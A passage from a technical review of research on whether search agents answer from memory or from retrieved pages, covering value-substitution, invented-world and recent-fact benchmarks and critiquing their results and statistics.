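| Question set | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
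|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The models cited those passages for those sentences only because of the planted text. Training the agents to answer correctly didn't make their citations noticeably more reliable, though with samples of this size, an improvement smaller than about seven percentage points could have gone undetected.

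A citation that moves is weak evidence about where the answer came from. Qwen may have learned who played the Joker from the Ledger article and then attached the wrong citation number, so the answer would still have come from a page. The added words also give the cartoon passage a little support for the answer. Khan and Bhuyan turned off the agents' own searching to keep the passages equal, so their rates may not apply to an agent that has collected its own evidence over thirty searches.

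Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, combined citations with value substitution to test directly where answers came from. They replaced a fact, usually a date, everywhere it appeared in the supplied passages. Across five Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers they could classify kept the original value, which had to come from memory. In an early version, they mistakenly left the passage titles unchanged, which roughly doubled the rates.

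In the four models with at least three billion parameters, 89 to 100% of the answers from memory had a citation, compared with 93 to 98% of the answers that followed the passages. The presence of a citation was therefore almost useless for telling the two apart. How often the models answered from memory depended on how implausible the false date was. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate rose from 4.6% when the date was moved by two to five years to 16.3% when it was moved by more than a century.

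Abbas and colleagues checked whether the cited page supported the answer, using a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. On Qwen2.5-7B's cited answers, this check separated memory from reading about as well as chance. None of the altered passages that Qwen2.5-7B cited contained the remembered value, so the checker missed the contradictions. Abbas and colleagues instead explain the result by saying that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with it, which can't have happened here but can happen with ordinary pages. If the agent remembers the right title and cites a real cast list, even a perfect checker will approve the citation.

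### Evidence from inside the model

Some researchers have looked in the model's internal activity for the source of an answer. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B simple questions, such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", once with a relevant sentence and once with an irrelevant one. They copied parts of the model's internal state from one run into the other and measured whether this made the model more or less likely to add a citation.

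Whether the model cited a document depended heavily on whether a name in the question matched a name in the document. Changing the model's internal state at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or remove the citation. The state at the answer mattered less than van Dort and Heuss had expected. They suggest that citing may be a separate process that runs alongside answering and is based on matching names. That would explain how a model can cite a page it didn't need, though they tested only one fairly small model on single-sentence documents.

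Abbas and colleagues compared ten ways of detecting answers from memory. The best compared the probabilities the model gave to the disputed word with and without the passages. Given one answer from memory and one from the passages, these methods correctly told which was which about 79% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Abbas and colleagues still consider these methods too inaccurate to use, because the methods measure what the model knew rather than what it used to answer. *FACTUM* (2026) also uses internal signals, including how much attention the model pays to the source documents, to detect false citations in long answers.

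All of these experiments supply the documents at the start. No published study appears to use a model's internal activity to trace the source of an answer after a search of many steps. The closest is *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), which trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on agents' internal states. The probe could detect whether a task required a tool, even when the agent then chose wrongly. Using the probe to steer the agent's response gave a better balance between accuracy and tool use than prompting alone. A similar probe might show whether a search agent could answer a question before its first query, but it would not show whether the agent relied on that knowledge after reading the search results.

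*Bridge Evidence* (2026), another study of a multi-step search agent, changes the retrieved evidence but not the model's internal reasoning. Its agent searches Wikipedia up to four times, and each new query depends on the latest passages and on everything the agent has read and written so far. This would be a problem for the comparison Abbas and colleagues used, because if an agent writes down a remembered title at step two, the title becomes part of the text it reads at every later step. Removing that text would remove the agent's own recollection along with the pages, so an answer that began in memory would appear to come from the web.

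## Asking about invented people, places and events

Asking about things that don't exist lets researchers rule out that an agent remembered an answer before it found one. The agent's queries and citations can't rule this out. If a television series and its cast appear only in documents written for the test, no model has trained on them, and an agent has to read the series' title before it can answer with it. Value substitution also puts false information on a page, but it changes only one fact, so the agent still has its memory of everything else.

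Scores on invented facts are hard to compare with scores on real ones. An agent may do worse on the invented ones because its memory no longer helps, or because the questions are harder.

### One world with two sets of names

Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SYNTHWORLDS*, made the comparison fairer by building two versions of the same small world, one with real names and one with invented names. They took a network of linked facts from Wikidata and had a language model rename the people, places and organisations in it. Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent, Toronto became Metrovale, and the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale. They shifted all dates by the same amount, so parents were still born before their children. Words for general things, such as "dog" and "oxygen", stayed the same.

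GPT-5-mini wrote a page about each entity using the invented names, then put the real names back to make a second version. Starting with the invented names kept it from adding facts from memory, such as mentioning Vienna on a page about Austria. As a check, the researchers told GPT-5-mini that the names were disguises, asked it to identify the real subject of each page, and removed every page whose subject it identified. Each version has more than 6,000 pages.

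They also wrote 1,200 questions that combine facts from several pages. One is about who Ryan Reynolds's birth city is named after, and the answer is George Vancouver. In the invented world, the same question is about Derek Veylan, who was born in Metronis, and the answer is Altheon Metronis.

If $P_R$ is a model's score with real names and $P_S$ its score with invented ones, the knowledge advantage gap is

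$$\text{KA} = P_R - P_S$$

The scores are F1, which gives partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one. Gu and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, two gpt-oss models and two Kimi K2 models, but left the Kimi models out of their overall results for these questions. None of the six is a current frontier model.

| Condition | GPT-5-mini, real names | GPT-5-mini, invented names | GPT-5-mini's gap | Gaps of the other three models |
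|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 15.5 to 19.8 |
| One search before answering | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 | 20.1 to 21.5 |
| Alternating searches and reasoning | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 | 8.5 to 14.7 |
| All needed pages supplied | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 | −10.3 to −4.9 |

GPT-5-mini scored 0.2 closed-book on the questions with invented names, which confirms that it couldn't recall or guess the answers. When it alternated between searching and reasoning, it scored 54.3 with real names and 38.1 with invented ones. The gap of 16.2 points means that about 30% of its score with real names came from knowing those names. Dividing its closed-book score with real names by its score with search would have given an estimate of 40%.

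### How far retrieval closes the gap

Searching in several steps reduced GPT-5-mini's gap from 21.4 to 16.2 points. Rearranging the formula shows what this 5.2-point reduction means:

$$\text{KA}_{\text{closed}} - \text{KA}_{\text{search}} = (P_S^{\text{search}} - P_S^{\text{closed}}) - (P_R^{\text{search}} - P_R^{\text{closed}})$$

The right-hand side is the search gain with invented names minus the search gain with real ones, or 37.9 − 32.7 points. Search added less with real names because the model already knew some of the answers. The gain with real names therefore understates how much an agent can find when it has to find everything.

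The 5.2-point gap is a net figure, because knowing the names can also make a search more useful. With a single search, this effect was larger and the gap widened to 25.4 points. One search may find the page for Ryan Reynolds but not the one for Vancouver. A model that reads that Reynolds was born in Vancouver may already know who the city is named after, but it can't know this about the invented city Metronis.

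Some of the gap may come from the search tool. In the single-search condition, its top five results included about 56% of the pages needed for questions with real names, but only 45% for the same questions with invented names. These figures were nearly the same for all four models, so the difference probably didn't come from the agents. The tool, HippoRAG 2, indexes and matches pages using language models, which may also work better with familiar names. Gu and colleagues suggest that such tools may not generalise well to new material. Repeating the test with BM25, which only matches words, would help to separate the search tool's effect on the gap from the agent's.

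A second task avoids this problem because it has no search engine. The agent starts on one page and has up to 30 steps to reach another by clicking links. When GPT-5-mini could see only the links, it reached the target in 50.8% of runs with real names and 19.8% with invented ones. When it could also read the pages, those rates rose to 52.3% and 30.6%. The gap shrank from 31.0 to 21.7 points, almost entirely because reading helped with invented names. With real names, the model seems to have already known most of the information on the pages that would help it choose links. The gap shrank for all six models, but it never fell below 9.1 points.

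The agents used what they already knew in their written reasoning. One agent looking for the page on the Brussels metropolitan area noted that Ghent is in Belgium, although no page it had visited mentioned Belgium. GPT-5-mini brought up such unseen entities in 48% of its steps when it saw only links, and in 35% when it could read the pages.

### Invented pages in a real encyclopedia

*ReSeek* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about training search agents to judge whether each search result is useful, but it also introduces FictionalHot, a test that mixes invented pages with real ones. The researchers sampled 10% of the questions in seven older question sets and had GPT-5 replace the real names with fictional ones. Taylor Swift, for example, became Lila Starling. GPT-5 also wrote Wikipedia-style articles containing new facts, such as an album release in 2007, and the researchers added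 these articles to a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

Without search, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 40.8% of the questions in TriviaQA but only 0.1% of those in FictionalHot, where its memory was almost useless. With search, an agent that Li and colleagues trained from the same model reached 6.1% on FictionalHot, and one trained from a model less than half the size reached 5.9%. Li and colleagues take the similar scores as a sign that FictionalHot measures reasoning separately from stored knowledge. But both agents got nearly every question wrong, which left little room for their scores to differ.

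Another of their experiments casts more doubt on these scores. The agents still scored 5.9% and 5.5% when they searched Google, which doesn't have the invented articles. Li and colleagues say they expected this because Google has no information about the fictional entities. But if the agents had got their correct answers from the invented articles, their scores should have dropped to almost zero.

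Li and colleagues don't explain where these answers came from. Lucky guesses seem unlikely, since the score without search was 0.1%. In the main text they give the training data as Natural Questions and HotpotQA, but in an appendix they call it "hot_benchmark", and Hot Benchmark is their name for a collection of tests that includes FictionalHot. This may just be a file name. But if the agents trained on the invented questions, they could have memorised some of the answers, which the test is supposed to prevent. The researchers also didn't test a model by giving it the right articles, so we don't know how many of the questions a model could answer once it had found those articles.

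### Invented events and a simulated search engine

Chen and colleagues' test, Mind-ParaWorld, uses invented future events but keeps real names. A language model takes two entities of the same kind, such as two football clubs, and writes a question about their future. A second model breaks the question into atomic facts, the smallest pieces of information needed to answer it, and works out the answer from them.

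One question asks whether Manchester United or Borussia Dortmund will get more playing time from players under 21 who transfer between the two clubs in the 2026/27 and 2027/28 seasons. According to its seven atomic facts, Ethan Graham moves to Dortmund at 19 and plays 1,830 minutes, while Milos Petrovic moves to Manchester at 19 and plays 540. Nobody else qualifies, so the answer is Dortmund.

A third model acts as the search engine. It receives the atomic facts and the agent's query, and always returns four made-up news results. If the query asks for one detail about one entity and matches a fact, at least one result includes that fact. If the query is narrow but matches no fact, the results give only background. If it asks for several things at once or for a comparison, the results contain vague commentary. An agent can therefore learn Graham's playing time at Dortmund by searching for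 that detail, but gets nothing useful if it enters the whole question.

Chen and colleagues generated 2,000 questions and had Gemini 3 Pro check that the facts were plausible and consistent, and that they led to the stated answer. They kept 1,608 questions. They then tested models under three conditions: with all the facts supplied, with search and advice on writing narrow queries, and with search but no advice.

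| Model | Correct, facts supplied | Correct, search with advice | Correct, search without advice | Facts found without advice | Searches per question without advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindWatcher 32B | 85.0% | 44.2% | 38.6% | 34.9% | 8.7 |
| GPT-5 | not tested | not tested | 33.2% | 19.2% | 8.6 |
| MiniMax-m2.1 | 82.5% | 40.0% | 31.8% | 28.3% | 10.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.0% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 12.3% | 1.9 |
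| Youtu Agent 7B | 67.9% | 4.2% | 5.5% | 0.7% | 0.7 |

The eight models that received all the facts answered 67 to 91% of the questions correctly, so most of the questions are answerable. Accuracy was much lower when the agents had to find the facts themselves. Qwen3-32B did best with the facts supplied, but when it had to search, it averaged fewer than two searches per question and its accuracy fell to 18.4%. MindWatcher, which did best when the agents searched unaided, is the researchers' own model.

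### Correct answers without the evidence

Some agents gave correct answers without finding the facts. In a version of the test with worked examples of good queries, Youtu Agent 7B searched about once every fifty questions and found 0.1% of the facts, yet it answered 5.5% of questions correctly. Many questions have only a few possible answers. The one about the two football clubs has two, so a random guess would be right half the time. The instructions also told agents never to refuse to answer, which encourages guessing.

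Chen and colleagues argue that a model can't work out the answers without searching because the events lie in the future, but they didn't test this by scoring any model without the search tool. Youtu Agent's score suggests that a model can get about 5% by guessing, but that is one small model, and others may guess better. Gemini 3 Pro's checks removed questions that it couldn't answer from the facts, but not questions that a model could answer without them.

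GPT-5's results on the hardest questions, those with at least 11 atomic facts, suggest that it could do better than 5%. It found an average of 8.4% of the facts, so it can't have found all of them for more than 8.4% of the questions. It still answered 22.1% of the questions correctly, so for at least 13.7% of them it was right without finding all the facts.

Some of these answers weren't guesses, since some questions don't require every fact. The real names may also have helped. One question compares Bruno Guimarães, a midfielder, with Rúben Dias, a defender, on statistics such as fouls and interceptions in the 2027/28 season. A model could use background knowledge of how they usually play to make an informed guess, especially since another language model made up the figures and had to keep them plausible. A closed-book run would measure the combined effect of guessing and background knowledge.

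### Are the invented questions harder?

A low score in an invented world wouldn't show how much an agent relies on memory in the real world, even alongside a closed-book score. GPT-5 scored much lower on Mind-ParaWorld than on BrowseComp-Plus, but the two tests differ in their questions, documents and search engines, as well as in whether memory can help.

 

*MemoReason* objects that earlier research may have compared questions of unequal difficulty. On the CofCA benchmark, for example, scores were lower on fictitious material, but the real and fictitious versions used different passages and questions, so a difference in difficulty could explain the whole gap.

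To avoid this, *MemoReason* turns the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles into templates and replaces every name, number and date under rules that keep the text coherent. If an article reports fourteen casualties, of whom nine were injured and five died, the new numbers must also add up. Each article has 12 questions and ten fictitious versions, so every question about real facts has ten counterparts with the same structure. A language model drafted the templates and questions, and 15 people checked them and corrected almost half of the questions and answers.

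All nine models did better on the real versions, by 1.3 to 5.3 percentage points overall. Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate rose from 4.3% on the real versions to 7.7% on the invented ones. The largest drop in accuracy for any type of question was 15.7 points, for a small OLMo model on questions that required inference rather than arithmetic or dates.

The models rarely made these mistakes by recalling the real answer. On reasoning questions, only 1.0 to 3.2% of their wrong answers matched the real-world fact. For four models, the rate was about as low when the researchers kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates. Familiar material seems to make a text easier to reason about even when the model doesn't copy an answer from memory.

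Gu and colleagues also matched their two worlds closely, but found the opposite when they supplied the pages. All four models did better with invented names. They suggest that memory distracts models from the text. Scoring may also contribute, because real people and countries often have several correct names. A model that answers "USA" can lose points if the reference answer is "United States", while an invented country has only the name on the page. *MemoReason* used a second model to accept answers with the same meaning, which reduces this problem.

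The paired design can't make the two versions equally difficult in every way. A model may find a name like "Velanthor" harder to keep track of than "France", regardless of what it knows about France. *MemoReason* also gave the models the document with each question, so its small gaps apply to reading, not searching. In SynthWorlds, the large gaps appeared only when the models had to find the pages or the route themselves.

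### What invented worlds leave out

An agent that does poorly with a simulated search engine might still be good at searching the web, because the two can respond differently to the same query. A broad web search can turn up a table with every transfer of the season, while the engine in Mind-ParaWorld gives at most one fact per query and none for a broad one. Explaining how to write narrow queries raised Qwen3-32B's score from 18.4% to 27.2%, so some of its failures came from not knowing the engine's rules.

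The engine's results can also reveal too much about the answer. Chen and colleagues show a run in which an agent had to find how much worse the basketball player De'Aaron Fox shot near the basket when a certain opponent was on the court. None of the agent's queries returned the figures, but one of the background results suggested a difference of more than 15 percentage points. The agent estimated 15 to 20, a range that included the invented answer of 19.9.

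Later models can also learn invented facts by training on a test's documents after researchers publish them. Mind-ParaWorld has an additional problem because its events have dates. The 2026/27 football season is now under way, and a model trained on reports about it may have learned about real transfers that contradict the invented ones. However, replacing an invented world costs less than replacing a set of handwritten questions. Gu and colleagues spent $372 on language models to build theirs, and the same software can produce new ones.

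A harder problem is that invented names prevent an agent from using knowledge that a good searcher should use. An agent looking for last week's court filing can't remember the filing, but it may know the court, the companies involved and where such documents usually appear. The agent that connected Ghent with Belgium used its memory in the same way, to decide where to look. The knowledge advantage gap includes both this help and answers recalled outright. On new facts about real people and places, GPT-5-mini would therefore probably score between its 38.1 with invented names and its 54.3 with real names.

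## Asking about facts newer than the model's training

Recent facts are also outside a model's memory, but they concern real people and places, so an agent can still use what it knows to decide where to look. Researchers don't need to invent a world or simulate a search engine, because the pages are already on the live web. But they lose the matched comparison that paired worlds allow. If an agent does worse on new facts than on old ones, the cause may be that it has no memory of the new facts, or that the questions or the available web pages differ.

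### How LiveBrowseComp selects its facts

*LiveBrowseComp*, whose closed-book, blocking and query-tracing experiments are described above, also introduced 335 questions about recent facts. The researchers started with six databases that date their entries: GDELT for world news, TMDB for film and television, RAWG for video games, CVE/NVD for software vulnerabilities, SportsDB for matches, and the US Geological Survey's earthquake records. They dropped any event whose main facts someone could have worked out from information more than 90 days old.

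They also removed widely reported events, because developers can add major news to a model within days through further training. A language model rated each news article on the reach of its audience, the fame of the people in it and its effect on society. This and other filters cut about 459,000 articles to 1,000. The researchers favoured films with few votes and no box-office revenue. They also excluded facts likely to change soon, such as league standings.

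Annotators wrote questions with one short answer and at least one clue from the past 90 days. The answer was not allowed to appear in the first three pages of results when someone searched for the question as written. Three other people tried to solve each question, and the researchers removed it if any of them succeeded within 30 minutes. Reviewers also looked for older pages that could replace the recent ones. A question stayed only if at least one recent page had no older substitute.

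In one question, the agent must name a film made by two production companies. One company takes its name from a 1970s budgeting method in which every cycle starts from zero, and the other has a five-letter name that suggests independent film or music. The film is about diaspora and the search for a home, and one artist directed it and played the lead. The answer is *Where do I go from Here?*, an eight-minute documentary released in Britain on 2 March 2026.

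A model may remember zero-based budgeting, and perhaps even the company, whose page dates from 2020. But it can't remember the film described in the clue, including its theme and its single director and lead actor, because the pages that support that description date from February and March 2026.

Other questions depend less on the new fact. One asks for the year of a flaw in an email marketing tool (2020). Its recent clue is that a different flaw, disclosed in 2026, had a severity score 0.7 points lower. An agent needs the newer flaw's score to check every clue, but a model that knows the older flaw could give the year without it. The reviewers checked that each question contained a new clue, but that doesn't guarantee that the clue is needed to answer the question.

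### Scores on old and new facts

Without tools, every model scored below 2%, so such shortcuts rarely worked. The table shows average accuracy over four attempts with tools and, where available, the closed-book scores from the evidence-blocking experiment.

| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Drop in points | Closed-book on the older questions, best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | 35.8 | – |
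| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | 28.9 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% | 27.9 | – |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 | 23.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 40.0% | 27.0 | – |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.4% | 31.7% | 30.7 | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 | 22.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.6% | 30.5% | 30.1 | 19.7% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 | 44.5% |
| GLM 5.0 | 59.0% | 28.5% | 30.5 | 21.3% |
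| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | 13.8 | – |

The abstract of *LiveBrowseComp* gives the drops as 25 to 40 points, but in the table they range from 13.8 to 35.8, with a mean of 28.6. The drops for both DeepSeek models are below 25 points.

The new scores are much easier to interpret than the old ones. If a model gets almost nothing right without tools, nearly all of its score comes from having them, so GPT-5.4's search gain is at least 41 points. On BrowseComp, by contrast, MiniMax's gain for a single attempt could be from about 16 to 49 points.

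### One model's effect on the rankings

Some models ranked differently on the new questions. GLM 5.1, which had the best BrowseComp score of the seven open-weight models and was fourth overall, came seventh. DeepSeek v3.2 rose from last to sixth.

*LiveBrowseComp* uses the Spearman correlation to measure how much agents' rankings change between benchmarks. The correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, and 0.74 between BrowseComp and the new questions. The paper concludes from this that rankings on static benchmarks don't reliably predict how well agents search for new facts.

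With only eleven models, a single model can determine the result. The scores in the table give a correlation of 0.77 rather than 0.74. Removing DeepSeek v3.2 raises it to 0.92, while the correlation with the Chinese benchmark stays at about 0.86. For the other ten models, BrowseComp therefore predicts the ranking on new facts slightly better than the ranking on another static benchmark.

DeepSeek v3.2's older scores are also somewhat doubtful. *EvoBrowseComp* lists the same 51.4% on BrowseComp and 65.0% on the Chinese version, using figures from developers' reports. *LiveBrowseComp* states that it ran all models with the same agent software. If its older scores for this model came from the developer instead, the 13.8-point drop is between two different agent setups as well as two sets of questions.

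*LiveBrowseComp* reports that the gap between the best and worst open-weight models shrank from 16.6 points on BrowseComp to 10.3 on the new questions, and argues that memory had exaggerated the differences. This result also depends on DeepSeek v3.2. Without that model, the gap grows from 9.0 points to 10.3.

### Does the drop measure lost memory?

*LiveBrowseComp* argues that scores fell because agents could no longer rely on memory. Its main evidence is that a separate group of human annotators, searching by hand, solved 30% and 31% of the two question sets. They also took similar amounts of time on both sets, and had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up.

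The paper's description doesn't give the number of questions tested, so it's unclear how strong this evidence is. With 100 questions from each set, the margin of error on the difference would be about 13 points.

The agents' search lengths also fit the argument. On BrowseComp, agents settled many questions within a few steps, as they would if they already had a guess to check. These short runs largely disappeared on the new questions. The 30-minute rule may explain some of this difference, though, since BrowseComp's writers removed only questions that another person could answer within ten minutes.

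The closed-book scores make it unlikely that lost recall explains the whole drop. Let $S_{\text{old}}$ and $S_{\text{new}}$ be a model's scores with tools on the two sets, and $u$ the share of the old questions it can answer from memory. If the only change were that the model could no longer recall answers, then

$$S_{\text{old}} - S_{\text{new}} \le u$$

This limit should be generous, because $u$ here counts the best of four attempts, while the other two scores are averages. Yet the drop exceeds $u$ for five of the six models with a closed-book score. Kimi K2.5 recalled 19.7% of the answers but lost 30.1 points, which is 10.4 points over the limit.

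The models that answered more questions correctly from memory did not lose much more, either. MiniMax's closed-book score is nearly twice that of any other model in the table, but its drop is smaller than GLM 5.1's. Across the six models, the Pearson correlation between closed-book score and drop is only about 0.3.

Memory may still account for more of the drop than $u$ suggests. An agent with up to 250 steps can check many more than four guesses, including some it would never give in a closed-book test. It also uses memory to choose its queries. An agent searching for a 1990s television series may have dozens of actors and their shows in memory, but it has much less about the makers of an eight-minute film from last month. Losing that background information would lower its score even if it could never recall the answers.

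Other parts of the drop may have nothing to do with memory:

- BrowseComp's answers have leaked onto the web, while the new questions had only just been written. An agent that copied leaked answers would lose points on the new set.
- Search engines may cover new and obscure pages poorly. The researchers deliberately chose obscure facts and used a single search provider, and they acknowledge that another provider could give different results.
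- People can filter a film or vulnerability database by date on its own website. The agents mainly sent queries to a search engine and fetched pages, so questions of equal difficulty for people may be harder for them.
- The subjects differ. GLM 5.1 answered 58.5% of the new sports questions correctly but only 18.5% of those on science and technology, so a different mix of topics could change both its score and its rank.

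Researchers could separate some of these causes by writing matched questions from the same six databases, half about events from the past 90 days and half about equally obscure events from several years ago. If agents did equally well on both halves, the age of the facts would explain little of the drop. Testing the agents closed-book on the older half would show how much memory could have helped.

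### New entries in Wikidata

*LIVESEARCHBENCH* comes closer to that design by applying the same procedure to two periods. It compares two dated copies of Wikidata and collects the facts that editors added or changed in between. One pair of copies is from September and December 2021, and the other is from May and August 2025.

The software turns these facts into questions at three levels. The simplest questions ask for one fact, such as which country will host a conference. Second-level questions combine clues, such as several clubs that a footballer has played for. Third-level questions make a clue vaguer, for instance by replacing a club's name with "a Saudi Arabian club", and add another step. A database query confirms that each question has exactly one answer. Each period has 300 questions, half of them at the simplest level.

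The table gives exact-match scores for Qwen2.5-14B, averaged over the three levels. The 2021 scores appeared earlier, in the discussion of repeated attempts.

| Qwen2.5-14B | Facts added in late 2021 | Facts added in mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 20.9% | 7.0% |
| With retrieved passages | 52.8% | 26.6% |
| Search gain | 31.9 points | 19.6 points |

*LIVESEARCHBENCH* concludes that retrieval matters more for new facts, which is true in relative terms. Retrieval multiplied the score by 3.8 for the newer facts and by 2.5 for the older ones. But the gain in points was smaller for the newer facts, even though the model's lower score without retrieval left more room for improvement.

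Here too, lost recall can't explain the whole fall, because the score with passages fell by 26.2 points and the closed-book score by only 13.9. The researchers acknowledge that the newer questions may simply be harder.

They also found signs that the search index was missing pages. When a version of the same model trained to search answered the simplest questions, its accuracy fell from 73.3% for the older facts to 29.3% for the newer ones. Its accuracy on second-level questions fell less, from 61.0% to 38.0%, so for the newer facts the simplest questions were harder than the second-level ones. The researchers suggest that many single-fact questions concern rare or newly added subjects with few indexed pages, and that the extra clues in second-level questions help the search engine find the right page.

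A fact that is new to Wikidata may have been published elsewhere long before. An editor can add a nineteenth-century politician's birthplace in 2025, but a model's training data may already have included it. This could explain some of the 7.0% that Qwen got right from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* avoids the problem by checking the dates of the supporting pages.

Search agents can do very well on recent facts that many news outlets have covered. *LIVENEWSBENCH* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) builds its questions from major news events, which *LiveBrowseComp* leaves out. Its test set covers November and December 2025, and each question draws on several articles about one event. Accuracy ranged from about 10% to 90%, depending on the model, the agent software and the number of searches allowed. The questions may also be easier than those in *LiveBrowseComp* in other ways.

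### Questions that agents write from the live web

Benchmarks written by human annotators are expensive to replace. *EvoBrowseComp* instead used three agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3.2, to write 400 questions in English and 400 in Chinese.

The first agent searches the web from a starting subject and writes a question whose answer depends on something that became known after 1 January 2026. The second checks whether other sources confirm the new facts and discards older facts that are too well known. The third draws the question as a network of facts and looks for unnecessary clues or shortcuts to the answer. It then tells the first agent how to make the question harder. The three agents repeat this process at least five times.

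The researchers then had six models answer each question three times with search. They removed questions that all six models could answer and those where over 80% of the attempts gave the same wrong answer, which suggested the question might have a second valid answer. Two of the researchers checked 400 of the finished questions and found that 87.8% had correct evidence, clear wording and an answer that followed from the evidence.

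| Model | English, closed-book | Chinese, closed-book | English, with tools | Chinese, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.0% | 14.0% | 46.2% | 38.3% |
| GLM-5 | 1.1% | 2.5% | 39.2% | 30.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.0% | 1.6% | 31.0% | 19.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 6.3% | 10.3% | 23.0% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.8% | 3.5% | 16.5% | 15.0% |

Two models in the table scored above 5% closed-book, and both did so in English and in Chinese. One, Claude Opus 4.8, may have trained on some pages from early 2026. The other, DeepSeek V3.2, came out in 2025, so it can't have, yet it answered 10.3% of the Chinese questions correctly. It must have guessed those answers or worked them out from older facts. DeepSeek V3.2 also wrote the questions, which may make its guesses more likely to be right.

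The scores with tools depend heavily on the limit of 40 tool calls per agent. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a smaller relative of V4 Pro, exceeded the limit on 75.5% of the English questions when it reasoned at full length, and scored 16.5%. With less reasoning, it exceeded the limit on 38.8% and scored 34.5%. The weights and the questions were the same, so neither memory nor the age of the facts can explain the difference.

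The two tests of recent facts therefore rank some models differently. DeepSeek V4 Pro is 6.6 points ahead of Kimi K2.6 on *LiveBrowseComp*, which allows 250 steps, but 14.5 points behind it on the English questions in *EvoBrowseComp*. Claude also has an advantage on *EvoBrowseComp* because the researchers removed questions that all six filtering models could answer. Those six included Kimi, GLM-5 and two DeepSeek models, but not Claude.

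The people who tried these questions solved 22% of them within two hours, compared with about 30% for BrowseComp in the other study. The two groups of people were different, but the new questions may well be harder, which would lower the agents' scores even if memory played no part.

### Questions whose answers have changed

Some questions have one answer in a model's training text and another on today's web. For example, if a mayor left office after the model's training ended, the training text will name the old mayor and a current page will name the new one. An agent's answer of the old mayor suggests that it answered from memory, while the new mayor's name suggests that it used the web. This test resembles value substitution, except that the change really happened, so the new value is true.

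Earlier tests of this kind, such as FreshQA, keep the same questions and update the answers. Zhang and colleagues point out that these answers often change slowly and predictably, so a strong model can answer many of the questions without search. Giving the updated answer is good evidence of searching only if the model couldn't have predicted it.

*BLINDTOCHANGE* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) uses 2,078 deaths and 751 departures from public office between February and June 2026, all after the models' reported training cutoffs. For each change, it uses a direct question about whether the person is still alive or in office, and an indirect question that requests recommendations without naming the person.

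The computer scientist Tony Hoare, for example, died on 5 March 2026. A tester can ask the agent directly whether Hoare is alive, or indirectly, by asking which veteran British computer scientists could write a foreword for a book on programming languages. An agent that suggests Hoare for the foreword is relying on outdated information.

An agent might also leave Hoare out by chance. To reduce this risk, the researchers asked each model the indirect question three times without search, and kept the question only if the model recommended the person every time. They then turned search on. The table shows the results when all models used the same search tool. An indirect answer counts as correct if it doesn't recommend the person who has died or left office.

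| Model | Deaths, asked directly, high effort | Deaths, indirect, low effort | Deaths, indirect, high effort | Offices, indirect, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.0% | 26.5% | 60.0% | 91.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 35.5% | 94.5% | 94.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.5% | 44.0% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100.0% | 77.5% | 84.0% | 93.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100.0% | 78.5% | 78.5% | 87.0% |
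| GLM 5.1 | 100.0% | 66.5% | 86.5% | 93.5% |

When asked directly, the agents almost always found the new fact. The direct questions about deaths covered only people who had died, so an agent that always answered "dead" would also have scored 100%, but agents with a working search tool probably didn't do that. On the indirect questions, the same agents often recommended people who had died, even though their instructions gave the current date and told them to search for anything that might have changed.

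Most of these failures happened because the agent never ran a relevant search. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and effort setting that Phukan and colleagues analysed, at least 75% of the failures on deaths involved no search that could have revealed the death. Claude Opus 4.7 ran no search on 68% of the questions about deaths at low effort and 23% at high effort. When it searched at least twice, it was right almost 80% of the time at both settings. On a set of 200 questions about deaths that five of the models shared, GPT-5.4 skipped searching on 58.5% at low effort and 2.5% at high effort, and its accuracy rose from 26.0% to 90.5%.

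How much an answer depends on the web therefore varies with how the user asks. BrowseComp's writers chose hard questions that tell the agent what to find. A request for speakers or a travel plan may look easy to answer from memory, so an agent may give an outdated answer without checking. The agents did better on questions about public offices, possibly because officeholders change often enough to prompt models to check.

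An outdated answer doesn't always come from memory. DeepSeek V4 Pro searched for whether the car builder Ed Iskenderian was alive in 2025. All five results predated his death in February 2026 and described birthday celebrations. The agent recommended him, and both its memory and the pages supported that answer. GLM 5.1 retrieved an article reporting the death of the quarterback Craig Morton but still recommended him. The article contradicted that answer, so memory is the more likely source, though older pages among the results may also have contributed.

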